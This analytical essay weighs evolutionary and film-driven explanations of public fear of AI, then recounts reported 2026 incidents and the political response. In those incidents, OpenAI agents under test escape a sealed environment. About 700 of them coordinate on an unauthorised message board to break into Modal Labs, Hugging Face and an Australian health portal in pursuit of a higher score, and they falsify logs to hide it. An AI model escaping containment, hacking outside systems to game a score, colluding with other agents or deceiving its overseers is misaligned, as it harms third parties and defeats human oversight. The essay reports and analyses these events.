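Philosophers call an argument "debunking" if it is meant to undermine a belief by explaining where the belief came from. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) makes fun of such arguments. Dated 1 April, it pretends to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. According to one of its seven proofs, people evolved a fear of large things because large rivals could beat our ancestors or steal their mates. The proof concludes that evolution is the true source of the belief in supersized machines, and so "we can safely assume this belief to be false".

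Cranes and ships are larger than people, so the reasoning must be faulty, and it is equally faulty when applied to intelligence. The paper appeared months before the Quillette essay, so it mocks this type of argument in general rather than the essay's version of it. The paper gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous.

An evolutionary explanation of the fear of AI undermines only beliefs that rest on that fear alone. Suppose a woman has weighed the arguments and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. She then watches a film about killer robots and feels dread. If she would have felt the same dread whether or not AI was dangerous, the dread is not evidence, and she should not raise her estimate. But she has no reason to lower it to zero either, because she based it on the arguments.

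The rule applies equally to Gilbert. If evolution explains why people ignore a danger, that does not show that the danger is real.

### Skynet and the finite pool of worry

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) blame cinema more than evolution for the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whom followers credit with superhuman powers. Conservationists apply the word similarly to species. The public cares about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think superintelligence is a charismatic extinction threat, like the tiger, because of Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, while climate change lacks charisma, like the mole-rat.

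The psychologist Elke Weber argues that people have only a "finite pool of worry", so greater concern about one danger leaves less for others. Agar and Vilaça fear that people will worry too much about Skynet and too little about the climate. They distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a danger, from extrinsic causes, such as a gripping film. They say that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but that part of the increase in worry had extrinsic causes.

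Agar and Vilaça can't say how large that part is, because they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they cannot show that people worry about it too much. They argue that a language model is unlikely to find nuclear launch codes in its training text. That is a fair response to the scenario in *Terminator 2*, but an AI agent that can break into computers doesn't need the codes to be in its training text. The break-ins of 2026 were new evidence, so by Agar and Vilaça's own definition they were an intrinsic cause for more worry.

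The evidence for a finite pool of worry is also mixed. In the Zurich experiments, greater concern about extinction did not reduce concern about AI's present harms, though the main results did not cover concern about the climate. Pew's figures on the economy provide another rough test. Between January and October 2026, the share of Americans very concerned about energy prices rose from 43 to 74 per cent. Concern about food prices also rose by 7 points, about housing by 4 and about finding jobs by 3. If worry were strictly limited, these other concerns should have fallen. They are related, however, because expensive energy raises other prices.

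Weber's own explanation is about attention, which may be more limited than worry. Voters and legislators can be anxious about ten problems but work on only a few. In an October 2026 Gallup poll of voters, climate change came last of 11 issues, with 29 per cent calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The figure was 50 per cent each for the economy and healthcare, and 47 per cent for the war in Iran. If something has pushed climate change aside, those issues are more likely to have done so than fear of rogue AI.

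### Too little fear and too much

The general idea of evolutionary mismatch doesn't predict whether people will ignore AI or dread it, because some evolutionary explanation will fit whatever the polls find. A follower of Gilbert can explain indifference by saying that AI lacks an enemy and a date, while a reader of the Quillette essay can explain dread by saying that AI resembles a dangerous stranger. *Artificial intelligence, fundamental motives, and evolutionary mismatch* is just as flexible. It proposes that some characteristics of AI suit people's evolved motives and others clash with them, and it lists angry faces, unfamiliar men and dark alleys among the signals that make people protect themselves. A chatbot is none of these, and it is hard to say in advance how closely it would have to resemble one to have the same effect.

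The idea becomes testable once its supporters name the cues and the kind of AI danger they mean. In Quinnipiac's poll, which allows a rough comparison, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits Gilbert's remark that people resent harm from a person more than harm from a machine. It fits the Quillette essay less well, since an autonomous agent's mind is stranger than a person's. But respondents may have thought human misuse was more likely, an explanation that requires no evolved cue.

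The October poll is harder to explain with Gilbert's list. People would lose the ability to make decisions without AI gradually, with no attacker and on no particular day, so this risk would rank low. Yet almost twice as many Americans saw a high risk of it as saw a high risk of extinction. It also resembles the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks describes. People who already rely on a phone to find their way home may have recognised this kind of dependence from their own lives.

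## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' computers. Earlier warnings about losing control of AI had mostly concerned the future, but this failure had already happened, and it involved known victims and agents that pursued a goal. This technological danger therefore had some of Gilbert's cues, so how people responded is a rough test of the claim that such dangers do not unite people.

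A strong response would support Gilbert's view that the cues matter, but it would undermine his gloomy conclusion, because the technology would have supplied those cues. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because the cues might have been too faint, or people might have been alarmed and still had good reasons not to act.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be a sealed environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped onto the internet and, to get a higher score, hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that developers share. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

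Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

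The agents also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

### How closely the break-ins matched Gilbert's list

Hundreds of agents that work together and cover their tracks resemble an enemy far more than carbon dioxide does. People could also condemn the agents' deception or OpenAI's failure to contain them. And the attack took days, while climate change takes decades.

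But the agents were after a better score and were not trying to hurt anyone. Nobody reported any deaths, and no rival group was behind the attack. The victims were technology companies that most people never deal with directly, so ordinary people had little reason to feel that the agents had attacked them, their country or humanity. The break-ins also gave little indication of when a catastrophe might happen, if one ever does. One of the three investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". The phrase fairly describes both the attack's importance and its limits, since a warning shot alerts people to a danger without hitting them.

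The test therefore involves only a small dose of the cues. It can't show how people would respond if AI agents killed thousands.

### From open letters to export controls

People responded to the break-ins, or at least after them, in very different ways. The table separates statements from commitments that someone could enforce.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff of rival AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI | Words |
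| July and August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | Voluntary action |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI then promises to match it | Voluntary commitment |
| 25 September | The US announces a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreement with no announced penalties |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary commitment |
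| 16 November | The US tightens limits on China's access to AI chips | Binding, but aimed at a rival |
| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in major military decisions | Spoken agreement, as an American official describes it |

### The companies and their staff

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,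 and Meta*, explains that they wanted a way to slow development if this ever became necessary and did not ask for an immediate pause.

This request makes sense if the obstacle to slowing down is competition. Suppose two companies each earn 6 units a month if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it earns 1 and the other earns 8, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both companies have promised to slow down for three months. A company that keeps its promise earns 18 units if the other does too. A company that cheats earns 8 in the first month. If the other company notices and starts racing as well, the cheater earns 4 in each of the remaining two months, for a total of 16, less than if both had kept the promise. If nobody notices, the cheater earns 24. In this calculation, whether the promise holds depends on how quickly each company can find out what the other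 is doing, not on fear of AI.

A public letter can also show people how many others share their view. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. He said the letter made him more hopeful that humanity would survive, partly because it proved that such a letter could win so much support. If AI researchers had underestimated their colleagues' willingness to slow down, as people in the Global Climate Change Survey underestimated their compatriots, the signatures would have corrected the mistake.

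It is less clear whether the break-ins prompted the letter. The letter opens with AI companies' belief that they are close to automating AI research, a concern that did not depend on what happened at Hugging Face.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment. Musk, whose company xAI makes competing systems, posted "Dario is right" without making a commitment.

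Outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide some of the monitoring that a joint slowdown needs, if rivals trust their reports. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit these evaluators but did not promise to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A single large company outside an agreement can undermine it, because the others risk losing customers to that company.

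Axios reports that the July attack led OpenAI to pause its own training. Altman told interviewers that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Gilbert would expect this kind of reaction from someone who has just seen a danger for himself.

The pause was short. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It announced another pause in September and said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI set that condition itself and also judges when it has met it. Pausing to fix a safety problem is sensible, but it is different from joining competitors in limiting AI development.

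### The White House and Congress

President Trump at first rejected new restrictions, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

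On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Voluntary promises can work. Barrett and Dannenberg's players mostly kept their pledges when they knew how much effort was enough, but mostly broke them when they didn't. No one knows how much caution would make advanced AI safe, so the accord's promises may be hard to keep.

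Trump sounded more open to rules in November. In *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, Frudd (2026) quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and working on them with China, though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At about the same time, he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

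By late November, alarm over the break-ins had not led Congress to pass a law on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June, before the break-ins, to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Frudd reports that neither had passed. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and added that "it can’t wait until 2027".

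She was responding to another warning from inside the industry. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he doubted that people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He called for a change from the industry's default path. His essay may show that concern was spreading to Meta, which had resisted a joint slowdown, but it was one executive's opinion and bound nobody.

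### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The Americans promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised one "in November 2026".

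The two governments can benefit from such a channel even if they dislike each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an AI system that accidentally shuts down a hospital through a cyberattack. If the system came from the other country, officials might mistake the accident for an attack by that country's government and retaliate. A quick explanation from that country could prevent this without requiring it to give up any of its AI.

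The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other about serious AI incidents, each would first need to require its large AI companies to report them. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought technical staff would probably have to run the channel. If companies did not have to report incidents, a government could learn of an accident too late to warn the other, however good the channel between them.

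Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described wider plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to placing obligations on the companies.

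Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

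The agreement also leaves its main terms undefined. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approves an entire campaign in advance has much less control than one who approves every strike, though both are involved. The governments also have not explained how anyone would check compliance.

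The two sides later confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Public reports do not make clear whether the meeting took place.

### A shared danger or a race

The same people often described AI in both ways. In his interview about the agreement with Xi, Bessent said the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead". He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and then told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd.

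Two countries can compete over AI and still agree to keep it away from certain decisions, just as the nuclear powers limited some of their tests while competing. But if American officials see Chinese AI as the danger and faster American AI development as the protection, more fear gives them a reason to speed up.

Companies also used both descriptions. Shortly before the staff letter, Anthropic published its position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of someone else's model. That month, Anthropic also endorsed the letter's request for an international effort.

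In the strongest measure of the autumn, the US government treated AI as a race and acted to slow its development only in the rival country. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they could rent computing power. The restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

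China objected to the chip rules and in early December warned against a "technological iron curtain". It has also proposed controls on exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack. In the same week, a US congressional committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the smuggling of his company's chips to China.

Chinese officials more often described AI as a danger for everyone. At a September press briefing, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That may reflect sincere concern, but the country that is behind also has more to gain from rules that hold back the leader. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already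 be close to the most the two countries could manage. He said China was near enough to the lead to believe it could catch up, which makes restraint harder for both countries.

### Other reasons for the response

Even a purely calculating person should have become more worried after July. Suppose a legislator thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI companies could not control their agents, and that a break-in like the one in July was four times as likely if they could not. The news would multiply her odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, raising her estimate to 50 per cent without any evolved alarm. To isolate the effect of the cues that trigger such alarm, a researcher would need news that was equally informative but less vivid.

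Commercial interest could explain some of what the companies did. Leading developers have less to fear from a slowdown that preserves their lead, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's products as well as the public. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January "also reads as a positioning statement". A company whose agents have broken into another company also has to reassure its customers. But OpenAI gave up training time when it paused, and researchers who signed the letter asked for tools that could slow their own work. Self-interest may have made these steps easier, but it may not have been the only motive.

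Companies might also have accepted weak promises to prevent stronger laws. This motive fits the White House accord better than the staff letter, because people who only wanted to keep the government out of AI would be unlikely to have asked it to help find ways to slow them down.

The approaching midterm elections in November might also have influenced the September agreement, but the losses by Trump's party cannot explain it, because he had agreed to the incident channel before the vote. He spoke more favourably of regulation after the losses. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo told Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

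Trade is a stronger rival explanation for the talks with China. The September agreement on AI belonged to a package that also covered tariffs and coal, and The Manila Times' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) also lists two pandas for an American zoo. Two governments that wanted to show progress could easily promise to talk about AI, because the promise didn't require either to give anything up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought farm trade was easier to settle than AI or chips and could build trust.

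Distrust may have weakened the response. Most people heard about the danger from companies that profit from AI and from politicians, who may gain by exaggerating threats, as high-ranking players did in Barclay and Benard's games. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues helped, since two of its three authors worked for an organisation other than OpenAI or its competitors and the third was a contractor there. But it covered only one incident, and the company involved controlled the investigators' access. The polls taken before and after July show no clear jump in public concern, and people who believed the reports could still doubt that a break-in at a software company was a sign of worse to come.

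### Comparing with earlier warnings

Many of these statements had precedents before the break-ins. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in January that AI could do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also predates July, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. The September essay was therefore not a sudden conversion. Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence of a change, because it was more than another warning.

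People had also made public appeals before. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Employees of competing companies had joined forces before, too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which nearly a thousand of them urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

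The earlier letter drew almost as many signatures as the July letter, from staff of only two companies. Its signers faced an identifiable human opponent, which fits Gilbert's argument, but they also had a simple request that their employers could grant at once. Senior executives backed the July letter, so the number of signatures understates its support.

The military agreement between Trump and Xi also has a close precedent. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The agreement Bessent described covers a wider range of military decisions, but the two countries evidently could make this kind of promise without any break-ins.

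The episode rules out the most extreme version of the pessimistic argument, that technological danger never brings rivals together. Competing companies made matching promises, and competing governments agreed to warn each other. The episode can't show that the break-ins caused this cooperation, because nobody knows what the companies and governments would have done without them. The lack of new laws doesn't show that the cues failed either, since legislatures had only a few months to act.

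Australia might provide a better comparison, because an agent breached an Australian government portal. Researchers could compare how Australians and their parliament responded with the response in New Zealand, provided no similar breach occurred there. If Australians pressed harder for binding rules, having a local victim may have mattered. But New Zealanders would have read about the breach too, so it would probably have had some effect on them as well.
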